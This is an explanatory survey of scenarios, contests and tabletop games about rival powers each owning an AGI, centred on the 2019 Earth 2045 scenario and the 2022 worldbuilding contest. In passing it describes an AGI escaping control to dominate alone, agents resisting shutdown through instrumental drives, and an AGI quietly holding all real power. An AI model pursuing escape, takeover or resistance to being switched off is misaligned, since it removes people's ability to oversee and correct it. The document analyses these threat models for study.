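# Future scenarios in which rival states and companies each own an AGI

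## What these scenarios are

Since 2019, research institutes, forecasters and entrants to a public contest have described futures in which rival powers each hold an artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is an AI system that can learn and reason across most domains at about human level or above. An early example is *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019), which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wrote for a conference. *Introduction to Earth 2045* describes a world with three leading AI systems, one American, one European and one Chinese. People direct all three and use them to keep political and economic order in three spheres of influence. The three powers share a monopoly on nuclear weapons, deal with one another under agreements that each side can verify, and stop anyone else from building a rival system.

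Authors set different thresholds for AGI. The 2019 lexicon requires a system that could pass a demanding Turing test (in which a judge must tell a machine from a person by conversation alone) and learn a new computer game at least as fast as a human does. For the institute's worldbuilding contest three years later, organiser Anna Yelizarova required a system at least as good as a human at every task. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, requires only that a system match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work. A machine could meet this standard years before it met Yelizarova's, so two scenarios that put AGI in the same year may describe quite different machines.

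Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than any person or group of people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The three systems in the 2045 story qualify by the 2019 lexicon, since each could out-think the whole of human society of 2019. Calling them "three AGIs" therefore understates what the American, European and Chinese powers hold.

The owner of an AGI is the state, bloc or company that holds it and, in principle, directs it. Whether owners could really direct such a system is disputed. A bloc is a state or group of states that a scenario treats as one power, usually the US, the EU or China. Treating the EU as one power is a large simplification, because it has 27 member governments.

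A future is multipolar if several AI systems or owners have comparable power, and unipolar if a single system or owner dominates. The online essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes two routes to a unipolar world. AI companies may work so closely with a government, or be so fully taken over by one, that a single project dominates. Or an AGI may escape control and dominate by itself, without an owner.

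### Forecasts, scenarios, built worlds and tabletop exercises

Only a minority of detailed stories about AGI are predictions, but readers easily mistake the others for predictions too. An objection that would discredit a forecast may be irrelevant to a piece of worldbuilding.

A forecast is a statement of what will probably happen, and events can show it to be wrong. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a story, with dates, of a race to superintelligence. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy, and they wanted others to be able to check years later who had been right. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already published a forecast in 2021 for the years up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027* calls that forecast a striking success and lists its misses. Kokotajlo expected US limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at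 Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

A forecast written as a long story is harder to score, and the fairest way is to test each claim separately. Suppose a story has twenty steps, each with a 90% chance of happening given the ones before it. The chance that all twenty happen is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the whole story is unlikely to come true. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that the real future would probably differ from *AI 2027* in many ways. In November 2025 he and his co-authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be an unlikely one when the probability is spread over decades. If 2027 passes without AGI, that will count against the forecast,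 though much less than the title suggests.

A scenario, in the wider sense, is a connected account of one possible future, and its writer need not think it likely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to Herman Kahn at the RAND Corporation in the 1960s and to the oil company Shell, which used it to weather the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors. Planners use scenarios to prepare for events that are plausible without being probable. A scenario is therefore wrong if its parts contradict one another or if some step in it could not plausibly occur, but not merely because its events never happen. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Keeler and colleagues) treats plausibility as the central test of quality and distinguishes it from probability, consistency and desirability.

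The Centre for Future Generations has published the method it used to choose its scenarios. Its researchers started with nine yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether AI agents can at least triple the speed of AI research, and whether twenty or more countries, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits. The answers can be combined in 512 ways, and the researchers rejected combinations that were inconsistent or implausible. One rejected combination had a single developer at least a year ahead of all others, a US lead over China of less than a year, and no international agreement. This is close to a contradiction if the leading developer is American. Another had the US and China in an all-out AI race although AI could not yet speed up AI research. This is logically possible, but the researchers thought governments would not race so hard without the prospect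 of runaway gains.

They also left out worlds in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They said such worlds were not unlikely, only less useful to policymakers. If a future is missing from a published set, that is therefore only weak evidence that the authors think it improbable.

Worldbuilding is more detailed and less predictive. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre, the institute's co-founder, described it as making up a fictitious reality together with its politics, technology, people and history, as the makers of Star Wars did. The contest's organisers required every writer to accept certain facts about the future, for instance that AGI had existed for at least five years and that the US, the EU and China were still the main centres of power.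 Each world also had to be one where people would want to live.

A built world fails if it breaks the ground rules, contradicts itself, is hard to believe, or describes a life that few people would choose. It does not fail for being improbable. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page says that "worldbuilding is not prediction", and Aguirre assumed that nobody would end up living in any of the worlds. An objection to the ground rules is harder to answer. When the institute announced the contest on an online forum, several commenters replied that five years of AGI would not leave the world so recognisable. If they are right, a writer could obey every rule and still describe an impossible world.

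In a tabletop exercise, players act for governments and companies, and their moves create the scenario as they play. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one such exercise at RAND, in which the players advised the US president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed what it considered the AGI threshold, and asked for government support. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, runs a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people that begins just after an American company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. According to the project's *About Us* page, there have been more than 30 runs, each went differently, and a few escalated to a world war.

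The model behind such a game can be wrong about the future, but a single session can't, because it only records what a particular group did on a particular day. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) acknowledge in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that the results of their free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's own picture of the world. In one of these games, three players acted as the American, Chinese and European presidents and reached a 2035 in which AGI reportedly existed and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%. Those figures came from a facilitator's judgement and are weak evidence about the real 2035.

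Players may also misjudge their roles. After 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a more structured successor, Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted that even American players found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. In the method's favour, Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who acted out a conflict together predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's place. However, those conflicts had known outcomes, and there is no past AGI race to compare the games with.

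A pattern across many sessions of a game, unlike a single session, amounts to a claim about how such races tend to go. In Intelligence Rising, several teams often reached radically transformative AI at about the same time, which gave a multipolar ending. It would be a mistake to expect the same of real races if the game's rules keep the teams closer together than real developers would be.

A scenario can also combine more than one of the four forms. Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when they wrote their forecast. *AI 2040*, a later scenario from their group, the AI Futures Project, is mainly a recommendation. Its authors do not expect governments to adopt its plan, but they do predict what would follow if governments did. Those predictions can be tested only if governments adopt something like the plan.

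### Why 2045

Yelizarova said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that the contest was set in 2045 rather than later because most people alive in 2022 could expect to see that year and so could imagine it easily, whereas in a very distant world a writer can reinvent almost everything. She wanted entrants to keep much of the present and show how people overcame problems already in view. She also called the date a constraint to focus the exercise. The rules still leave room for large change, because AGI arrives by 2040 at the latest and entrants have 23 years of history to fill.

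The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil had already named 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* as the approximate date of the singularity, a point at which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) finds that he chose the date largely by extrapolating the progress of computer hardware and guessing how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. Kurzweil later told Science Friday that he still expected the singularity in 2045, and he had long predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029. In the Earth 2045 timeline, a machine passes a hard version of the test in 2028, so the two chronologies are close up to that point.

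Yelizarova did not mention Kurzweil in her answer, and her 2045 is nearly the opposite of his. He expects a break in history, while the contest required a world in which familiar powers hold an uneasy balance. The date has since come to look late. The Centre for Future Generations considers it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the US and China had not delayed it.

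### From the 2019 summit to the scenarios of 2026

The Augmented Intelligence Summit, held in California on 28–31 March 2019, was set in a fictional world, Earth 2045. *Augmented Intelligence Summit* (Gronlund, 2019) set out a programme in which small groups would invent a day in the life of someone in 2045, and red and blue teams would attack and defend that world. Shahar Avin, a Cambridge researcher, was to lead a role-playing simulation. He and his colleagues published their paper on role play in late 2019, and Intelligence Rising grew out of the same work. The worldbuilding contest in 2022 drew 144 teams from 44 countries. A year later the Future of Life Institute made a podcast series, *Imagine a World*, about eight of the entries.

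The scenarios published in 2025 were set in the nearer future and were more often about danger. *AI 2027* appeared in April. In July, RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* presented eight scenarios for how AGI might affect the world order, and in October RAND reported on its game about the Chinese and American AGI programmes. *The future of AI*, written for European policymakers by the Centre for Future Generations, described five futures, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

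In 2026 the scenarios focused more on what governments should do. *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on in July, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. In August The Millennium Project (2026), a futures research group, released a book that combines five global scenarios of the transition to AGI with proposals for national and international regulation.

### Ownership, control and readers' reactions

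All this work raises three questions, one of which is who owns the AGIs. In the 2019 scenario, three great powers own them, while *AI 2027* starts with a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Governments and companies answer to different people, and a lead of a few months may or may not be enough to leave only one owner.

The scenarios also differ on what keeps the AGIs under control. The aspirational scenarios were written for a contest whose rules required entrants to assume that AGI had stayed safe and explain how. *AI 2040* predicts that people will lose effective control if the present race continues.

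Readers' reactions to these scenarios are hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute planned to invite public feedback on the contest's finalists and hoped the winning worlds would suggest policies and better ways to talk about AI. But people who like a story about 2045 may like the future it describes, the writing, or only the ground rule that nothing has gone badly wrong.

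## Earth 2045: American, European and Chinese AGI in a 2019 scenario

The Future of Life Institute wrote Earth 2045 as a starting point for participants in the Augmented Intelligence Summit. It consists of a short description of the world, a glossary and a timeline from 2021 to 2044. The institute presented its premises as the defining features of a fictional world that it considered plausible and attractive, not as predictions or necessarily as goals. The scenario leaves out much of what a reader would want to know about the three owners, partly because the institute wanted participants to work it out.

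### The top tier and the AIs beneath it

The institute ranked AI systems by capability but named only the highest level, the "top tier", which holds the American, European and Chinese systems. Each is a large collection of AI services together with the people who govern them, and can carry out those people's orders far more ably than humans could. Each power has its own "flavor" of AI services within its sphere.

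This world also has many individual AI systems and agents below the top tier, and many of them reason about as well as a human. These would probably count as AGIs under the institute's definition, so the three powers monopolize superintelligence but not AGI.

Among lower-level systems, the institute said most about the fiduciary assistant, a personal AI with a legal duty to act in its owner's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client. If the owner asks for help with an obvious crime, the assistant refuses and tries to dissuade them, but does not report the request. Narrow AI, which has only a limited set of abilities, is everywhere. The institute classed every AI system of 2019 as narrow.

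AI companies in Earth 2045 aim to build systems that are not conscious, and most people believe they have succeeded. Owning conscious beings would be hard to defend in a world that is meant to be attractive, and this premise avoids that problem.

The top tier's general task is to keep the world politically, technically and economically stable, and the Future of Life Institute gave it broad powers to do so. It has a monopoly on nuclear weapons and other large-scale uses of force, and it bans rival superintelligences, whether they are single agents or systems of services. It also enforces the laws and regulations for less capable AI.

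The nuclear monopoly is a very large assumption. In 2019 Russia had one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also had nuclear weapons. The timeline has no entry for any of them disarming, and Russia does not appear in the scenario at all. Somebody must have persuaded or forced these states to give up their weapons, which could easily have been the most dangerous episode in the scenario's history.

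There are still only three owners in 2045 because they can suppress rivals. A fourth state or a rich company might well be able to build a superintelligence by then, but the existing owners would stop it. They are less successful at policing weaker AI systems. Attackers have used AI to cause serious disruption and loss of life around the world, through physical and cyber attacks and by spreading harmful ideas.

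### How each power came to hold its system

Europe develops AI through a public institution, and the scenario mentions no companies in its account of European development. In 2024 the EU sets up a well-funded International Center for the Study of Artificial Intelligence, which demonstrates a high-level AI system in 2030.

In the US, an agent built by Google DeepMind passes a difficult Turing test at a public event in 2028, and Google's annual revenue reaches $1 trillion two years later. The US government does not sign a contract with Google to form a national Strategic AI center until 2037. The timeline covers the contract in a single line and leaves unclear who owns the American system. If Google keeps the engineers and the code, the government may depend on a supplier it cannot replace. If the center takes them over, the contract amounts to a partial nationalization. Either arrangement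 could produce the 2045 that the institute described, but different people would direct the American system.

The scenario does not explain how China gets its AGI. The only Chinese event in the timeline before 2041 is a massive programme of income redistribution in 2026, which has nothing to do with building AI. In 2041 the Chinese government appears with a system equal to the other two. It might have built the system itself or taken control of a Chinese company's, and nothing in the text makes either more likely.

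In 2041 the American centre, the European centre and the Chinese government announce what the timeline calls "a threefold AI-mediated treaty". The institute did not explain "AI-mediated", but in its description of the world, the top-tier systems, which combine people and machines, negotiated the agreements between the powers. AI therefore seems to have helped negotiate the treaty, and it may also monitor compliance. Monitoring is harder to arrange, since each power would have to trust a system that a rival might have built or tampered with.

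When the scenario opens in 2045, the treaty and the order that the institute called stable are also only about four years old. At least eleven years passed between the European demonstration and the treaty, and the timeline does not explain why no power used a temporary lead in that period to shut out the others.

Of the three owners, the US and Europe are closer to each other than either is to China. In 2035 the members of NATO, the military alliance that links the US with most of Europe, expand their treaty to cover high-level AI. China has no such agreement until 2041. Even in 2045, significant tensions remain between China and the other two blocs, which regard it as a full surveillance state. In a crisis, the three owners might therefore split into two sides, with the US and Europe against China.

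### How Comprehensive AI Services work

The top-tier systems follow a design called Comprehensive AI Services. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and circulated it in online documents from 2016 to 2018. He collected these in a report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), in which he argued against the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more intelligent.

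The basic unit is a service, which Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines as an AI system that performs a task within set limits on what it delivers, what resources it uses and how long it takes. To make one, researchers choose a problem, define the range of possible solutions, state what counts as a good solution, and run an optimisation method to search for a system that performs well.

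Drexler uses translation as his main example of why great knowledge does not by itself give a system plans of its own. A translation service takes in a text, produces another text and stops. It might translate better with superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but developers who optimise it for quality and efficiency would push it to spend all its computation on the text it is translating.

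Services can call one another. A self-driving car, for instance, relies on separate services for perception, planning and guidance. In larger collections, some services only coordinate others. The people in charge can use any service directly.

The design becomes general once its services include developing new ones. Drexler divided this work into tasks such as interpreting a person's request, asking for clarification, suggesting designs, building and testing a system, and monitoring it in use. A collection of services that can do all this can build a service for a new task when someone asks, so it does not need every skill in advance. The Future of Life Institute calls the collection "comprehensive" if the whole amounts to a high-level AGI or a superintelligence.

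Such a collection could also improve very quickly. Drexler argued that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks step by step, and that the parts of AI research not yet automated are human tasks. He concluded that AI can gradually automate AI research, with each improvement speeding up the next. The improvement takes place across a whole research process, in which stable systems build other stable systems, so no single machine has to redesign itself. Drexler thought that basic research of this kind could run fast with fairly little human guidance, but that applications would need much more, since developers have to find out what people want.

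### Why the institute chose tools over agents

The Future of Life Institute distinguished agent AIs, which pursue their own goals, from tool AIs, which developers build to achieve a human's goals. Most AIs in Earth 2045 are tools, by design or by law. The institute said that one of several reasons to build AI from separate tools was to prevent a single "black box" intelligence from developing instrumental drives that conflict with human goals or wellbeing.

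An instrumental drive is a tendency to seek something because it helps with almost any other goal. An agent with any long-term aim will usually do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so it may resist its owners even though nobody gave it a hostile goal. Drexler argued that a system with a short, bounded task has no such reason to resist. For example, a translation service would do its job worse if it tried to acquire more computers.

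He also gave the practical reason that developers who separate building a system from using it can test a finished, stable product before release, whereas an agent that keeps rewriting itself may no longer be the system they tested.

Drexler's more important claim for a world of rivals is that services could do anything useful that a self-improving agent could do and would be easier to build, so there would be little incentive to risk building an agent. If he is right, a careful owner does not fall behind a reckless one. But if agents are more powerful than services as well as more dangerous, each of the three owners would fear that another was secretly building one and would be tempted to build one first. The top tier of Earth 2045 could then stay as it is only while the three powers check up on one another.

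Drexler made a similar argument about handing decisions to machines. He accepted that competition would push people to give AI control of fast, tactical choices, such as those on a battlefield. He thought strategic choices were different because speed matters less and people have time to evaluate the advice they receive. His argument fits a scenario in which people still govern systems far more capable than themselves, although whether those systems would remain tools under competitive pressure is a separate question.

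Drexler's report acknowledges that services could help people to build dangerous agents, empower bad actors and supply addictive products, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a collection of services need further study. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that the report neglected foundation models, which are large models trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Its author had understood Drexler to mean that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. If most services run on one general model, they are less independent than they look, and a flaw in that model could affect all of them. Drexler's own update, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, takes account of large language models but still describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

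The institute adopted Drexler's design but not his whole view of the future. He considered the design compatible with either strong or weak centralisation, and expected the capacity for AI research to be spread widely, whereas in Earth 2045 three owners hold the most capable systems. He also argued that a world with strong AI-based defences could contain hostile superintelligent agents. In Earth 2045, the owners try to make sure that nobody builds one.

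Drexler wrote in his preface that his work made the question of what AI systems might choose to do look fairly tractable, and drew attention to what humans might choose to do with them. The human question is especially important in Earth 2045, where three governments or their partners hold obedient superintelligences and all the world's nuclear weapons, because an AI's obedience doesn't protect people from its owner.

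### Superintelligence without superhuman agents

The scenario appears to contradict itself about how intelligent its AIs are. The Future of Life Institute begins its description by saying that people managed AGI carefully to avoid individual AI agents "of far beyond human intellect", but the glossary classes each of the three top-tier systems as a superintelligence.

The two statements can both be true if "individual" and "agent" are read strictly. The glossary defines superintelligence by what a system can do "in its totality", and it counts the top-tier systems as combinations of humans and machines. Drexler pointed out that organisations already have superhuman competence. An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner, though none of its employees could do so alone and none needs to be superhuman. In the same way, a top-tier system could out-think the society of 2019 although no single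 component had a far-superhuman mind.

This answers the charge of plain contradiction, but the top tier's job still fits the design badly, because a service does a bounded task and then stops, while keeping the world stable and suppressing rivals has no end point. People could hold the open-ended goal themselves and give the machines one bounded task after another, but they would then have to judge the work of something much more capable than they are, every day for decades. They would probably need other AI services to help them, and would have to judge those too.

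Another difficulty, which Drexler accepted, is that an organisation can seek power even if none of its tools does. He thought that services would not need instrumental goals such as gaining resources, but that the human organisations using them might pursue such goals eagerly. Each top-tier system includes such an organisation, so the system as a whole could behave much like the power-seeking agent that the institute wanted to avoid, with the ambition coming from the people.

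### What the participants did with the scenario

Gronlund, announcing the summit for the institute, described it as an experiment to test whether people could inclusively develop a shared, concrete and realistic vision of a good future with AI, and whether this could inform policy, industry and research. The experiment was loose, since the announcement gave no measure of success. Inclusiveness was also hard to test with these attendees, because admission was by invitation or application and tuition for the four days near Santa Cruz cost $495 (Kumar, 2019, *FLI January, 2019 Newsletter*).

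The method came largely from Gaia Dempsey, an entrepreneur who helped to organise the event. In *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, she divided worldbuilding into four stages. A group gathers knowledge from research and experts, predicts how connected systems will have changed by a chosen date, records the resulting world in a usable form, and uses it to try out policies or products. The group begins with a few fixed "seed" premises and follows their consequences. If all education took place in virtual reality, for instance, someone would have to ask what the server farms did to the environment, who held power over the system, and how a school could punish a pupil who could log out. Dempsey wanted the premises, which the Earth 2045 document supplied, to be believable without constraining the participants too tightly.

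In *AIS Program*, Gronlund (2019) asked everyone to read the Earth 2045 scenario in advance. On the first evening, groups of five to seven people were to invent a character living on Earth 2045 and describe a day in that person's life. The exercise was partly an icebreaker, but it also forced people to be specific. Aguirre later gave an example on the Future of Life Institute podcast. Once a character gets into a self-driving car, the group has to decide who owns the car, what happens if the passenger has been drinking, and whether the car spies on the people inside. A general discussion of automated transport could easily miss all three questions.

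The next morning's exercise was about whole systems rather than one person. Each group was to take a subject such as healthcare, manufacturing or democratic processes and work out what would have to be in place by 2045, what would follow, and how the world had got there. In the afternoon, the participants were to combine their results into a single timeline, and then red and blue teams were to attack and defend the world they had made.

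The institute described the timeline as "extremely incomplete" and asked participants to debate it and add detail. It had no entries for 2036, 2038, 2040, 2042 or 2043. These years all fall in the decade when the American centre appears and the three powers make their treaty, so participants had the least guidance on the part of the story that matters most for ownership. They also had to explain events that the institute had only named, including why three rivals would sign a treaty.

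On the third day, groups pursued goals in a simulation set in Earth 2045 and found out whether they succeeded. Gronlund compared it to a quest in the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Six Month Report* (2019) confirms that Avin ran this session. Participants spent the remaining time on practical proposals. They were to pitch ideas in one minute each, form teams around them, and present the results on the last morning.

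The event seems to have been smaller than planned. The programme allowed for about 15 groups of five to seven, or 75 to 105 people, but Aguirre remembered 40 or 50. That is enough for only six to ten groups that size, so either some subjects had no group or the groups were very small.

Most of the evidence about the summit's results comes from its organisers. The Future of Life Institute traced several of its policy initiatives to the summit in *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, but did not name them. Aguirre credited the worldbuilding with the idea of fiduciary AI assistants and said that it had led to two published papers, which he doubted would have come about otherwise.

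One paper that fits his description is *AI loyalty* by Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020). They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose any that remain, and put the user's interests first. They argue that doctors and lawyers have a legal duty of this kind, while an AI system may only appear to serve its user. A second paper, *AI Loyalty by Design*, followed in 2022, and *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) cites both.

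However, the document that participants received before they arrived already included fiduciary assistants, with one date for their launch and another for their legal standards. The scenario's writers therefore deserve at least part of the credit, and the example is weak evidence for the value of the group exercises. The idea also owes little to the three-power order, because a person can need a loyal assistant no matter how many countries, if any, have a superintelligence.

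## The 2022 worldbuilding contest: fixed premises and the worlds built on them

Three years after the summit, the Future of Life Institute gave similar premises to the general public in its 2022 worldbuilding contest. Entrants had to keep the US, the EU and China as the main centres of power, but could decide how many AGIs existed and who owned them. The prizewinners described below mostly chose something other than one AGI for each power.

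### Teams, prizes and the parts of an entry

The contest opened on 1 January 2022 and closed on 15 April. The Future of Life Institute counted 352 entrants in 144 teams from 44 countries. Judges picked 20 finalists and ranked them after a period of public feedback.

First prize was $20,000. Two entries could win $10,000 each for second place, five could win $2,000 each for third, and ten could win $1,000 each for fourth, so almost every finalist could expect some money. The judges could also award up to five prizes of $2,000 for anything they especially liked, such as a good film in an otherwise weak entry. These prizes total at most $70,000, although the institute advertised a purse of $100,000. Larger teams may account for the difference, because the prizes grew with team size. Aguirre said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that a team of five would get double the listed sum, so each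 member would receive two-fifths of what a lone winner would. He wanted people to work together, and splitting a fixed prize would have discouraged them.

An entry had four parts. The largest was a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for each year. Judges marked down shorter timelines and disqualified any with fewer than ten years. Entrants also wrote two short stories about a day in someone's life in 2045, answered a list of prompts, and made a non-text work such as a picture, film or piece of music. The parts had to fit together. For example, a character in a story might deal with an institution from the timeline.

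The artwork was an obstacle for some people. When the Future of Life Institute announced the contest on a forum, several commenters said they could write but had no talent for anything else, and one planned to try an AI image generator. Jackson Wagner, an aerospace engineer whose team won a second prize, said on the institute's *Imagine A World* podcast that he couldn't do the art himself and feared his stories would sound just like his answers to the prompts. He recruited Diana Gurvich to make a mural and Holly Oatley to write the fiction.

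### What each ground rule excluded

The contest had seven ground rules. The first set the year as 2045, and the second required that AGI had existed for at least five years. This excluded worlds without AGI and worlds where AGI had only just arrived and nobody yet knew whether it was safe. Entrants who expected slower progress had to put their own view aside, so the arrival dates in these worlds do not show what their makers believed. The maker of one third-prize world, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that he expected AGI to develop much more slowly than in his story.

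The third rule was that technology was advancing rapidly and AI was transforming the world "sector by sector". A stagnant world would break this rule. Read literally, the rule also excluded a world in which AGI changed everything at once. One forum commenter thought the phrase made the rules impossible to meet, since a real AGI would revolutionise all industries together. Another thought the phrase was compatible even with a singularity, though it would greatly understate one. Yelizarova read it more practically, as allowing someone who knew about a field other than AI to build a world around the changes in that field.

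Each world also had to keep the US, the EU and China in "a steady, if uneasy, power equilibrium". Aguirre said that this ruled out both a single world government and a scattering of small "balkanized" powers. It also ruled out one state using AGI to dominate the others, the outcome that many writers on AGI fear most. But it did not rule out a single AGI, a company-owned AGI, or an AI more capable than any government, provided that the three powers stayed roughly level.

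The rules also required India, Africa and South America to be rising quickly as major players, so a world in which the three leading powers kept all the gains from AGI would not qualify. Aguirre wanted the rising regions to be a little less central than the three leading powers, so an India fully equal to China would have fit the rule only loosely. Russia does not appear in the rules or in the 2019 scenario.

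The sixth rule was that there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes. Aguirre's examples were a pandemic that killed half of humanity and a nuclear war between the US and Russia, so the rule still allowed for many smaller disasters. *Timeline to 2045* (Wood, 2022), the futurist David Wood's published answers to the contest's prompts, describes a cyber war between Iran and Israel, an exchange of missiles between North and South Korea, and an intense cyber battle over Taiwan, all before 2029. Whether the Korean exchange counts as a major war depends on how many people it kills, and Wood said only that the number of missiles was small.

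Finally, the world could not be dystopian, and its future had to look bright. Aguirre gave *1984* as an example of what he did not want. Yelizarova argued that this rule made the exercise harder, because describing a good future in detail requires answers to the most pressing problems of the present. Entrants seem to have interpreted the rule loosely. Wagner wrote on the forum that he was surprised by how dystopian many of the stories were, with overpowerful corporations and a climate crisis in the background.

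### Fitting AGI into a familiar world

Aguirre acknowledged "a little bit of tension" between the power of AGI and a world that had changed so little. He expected AGI to be able to do most jobs, including intellectual ones, and productivity to soar, yet the rules kept the same three powers in much the same positions. Entrants had to resolve this tension by explaining why AGI had neither gone badly wrong nor completely changed the world, and which events and institutions had made that possible.

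Some forum commenters thought that no story could both follow the rules and be plausible. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI and a more unipolar world within five. An organiser who was partly responsible for the rules replied that the aim was a scenario that was interesting, but not too interesting. The institute had changed "one thing at a time" and did not claim that the result was the most probable future. The organiser added that forecasters on the website Metaculus then put the chance that takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, would last more than 60 months at about 20%. That is high enough to make a slow takeoff worth exploring, though the forecasters thought a faster one much more likely.

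Another commenter tried to show that the dates could work. He started from a common definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy takes eight years to double before it first doubles in two. Doubling in eight years requires average growth of about 9% a year (1.09^8 ≈ 2), roughly twice the usual rate. If AGI is whatever AI exists when growth reaches 9%, and this happens halfway through the eight years, then four years of the slow doubling remain, followed by two years of the faster one. Growth would therefore become explosive at least six years after AGI. If AGI had arrived in 2040, a story set in 2045 would take place just before that.

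The calculation depends on a loose definition of AGI. A system that met Yelizarova's stricter definition might well push growth far above 9%. The calculation also leaves the political problem unsolved. As a critic replied, even an economy that doubled in eight years would disrupt relations between states. The rule about the three powers is therefore harder to defend than the rule about the date.

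Other commenters looked for unexpected ways to satisfy the rules. The user kokotajlod, presumably Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, suggested a 2045 in which the AGI holds all the real power. It delegates decisions to the US, the EU and China because people still want them to matter. It also releases new technology slowly because people have asked it to spare them the shock. This world satisfies every ground rule, but the balance between the powers exists only because the AGI maintains it.

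Wagner, who was defending the contest, thought this was the kind of work the institute wanted, and added some possibilities. AGI might hit a technical limit slightly above human level. Or AI might already be out of control in 2045, with the disaster still a few years away. He expected the judges to dislike that world because, although it follows the rules about events, it is hardly one to aspire to. After writing several long comments, he realised he could have written an entry in the same time, so he entered.

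Another solution is an AGI that hardly anyone uses. Wagner, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, recommended one finalist's world in which people keep AGI away from practical affairs while narrow AI remakes everything else. Most inhabitants neither know nor care about the difference between the two. This easily explains why AGI has not upset the balance of power, but it means readers can learn little from this world about what happens when rivals each own an AGI.

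### The prompts about power and control

The launch announcement listed fourteen prompts. Ten were about topics such as inequality, life expectancy, human rights and what people find fulfilling. The other four were about AGI and power, and entrants had at most 250 words for each answer, or 500 for the one on national decision-making.

In the safety prompt, AGI had existed for years and "humans are still alive". Entrants had to explain how their world had kept AGI safe and controlled, "at least so far", which left open whether control would fail after 2045. Nobody in 2022 knew how to guarantee the safety of an AGI, so a short answer could hardly contain a technical solution. Wood relied on a set of "Singularity Principles", under which developers should decide in advance what outcomes they want, identify what properties a good technology should have, develop it responsibly, and keep revising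 the principles themselves. In his world, fear of a catastrophe brought even bitter ideological enemies together to review their progress. His answer explains why people agreed to be careful, but not how engineers made the AGI do what they wanted.

For the prompt on distribution, entrants had to say whether their world had one AI system much more powerful than the rest, a few such systems, many of similar capability, or something else. The organisers did not ask who owned the systems, and the number of systems does not determine the number of owners, since several governments can share one AGI or one company can run a thousand. In many entries, readers have to infer the owner from answers to other prompts.

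The third prompt asked how the world had avoided "major AI/AGI arms races and wars", though the ground rules had excluded wars but not arms races. In Wood's entry, several arms races still took place in the 2020s before a new generation of leaders ended them. The leaders agreed to have independent narrow AIs monitor all work on possible weapons of mass destruction, an arrangement modelled on earlier inspections for chemical and biological weapons. The public distrusted so much surveillance at first, but accepted it after the operators used cryptographic methods adapted from blockchains to show that the software was trustworthy.

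Entrants also had to say where national decision-making power lay in the US, the EU and China, and whether advanced AI had changed this. In Wood's EU, a "house of AI" suggests amendments to proposed laws and explains its reasoning, while human politicians decide. They increasingly accept its advice, though "never uncritically", so the AI could gain a lot of influence without any change in the law. In his US, a new voting system breaks the hold of the two main parties. China adopts fuller democratic reforms after AI fact-checking improves public debate. In the world built by Wagner's team, Americans use prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, to judge whether a policy would improve agreed measures of social wellbeing. None of these answers requires a government to own an AGI, and in both worlds AI helps governments mainly by giving them better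 advice.

### Six worlds and their owners

Of the six worlds below, five won prizes and the sixth is Wood's, which he published on his blog.

| World | Leading AI in 2045 | Who holds or directs it |
|---|---|---|
| Core Central | One system with regional branches | No single state; a UN agency checks its decisions |
| To Light | One system | A global alliance builds it, and it returns control to people |
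| Peace Through Prophecy | Several limited systems in one programme | States jointly, under a treaty |
| Wood's entry | Company AGIs that have merged into one | Local political leaders decide its uses |
| Digital Nations | Many "digital persons" | No named owner; some found their own nations |
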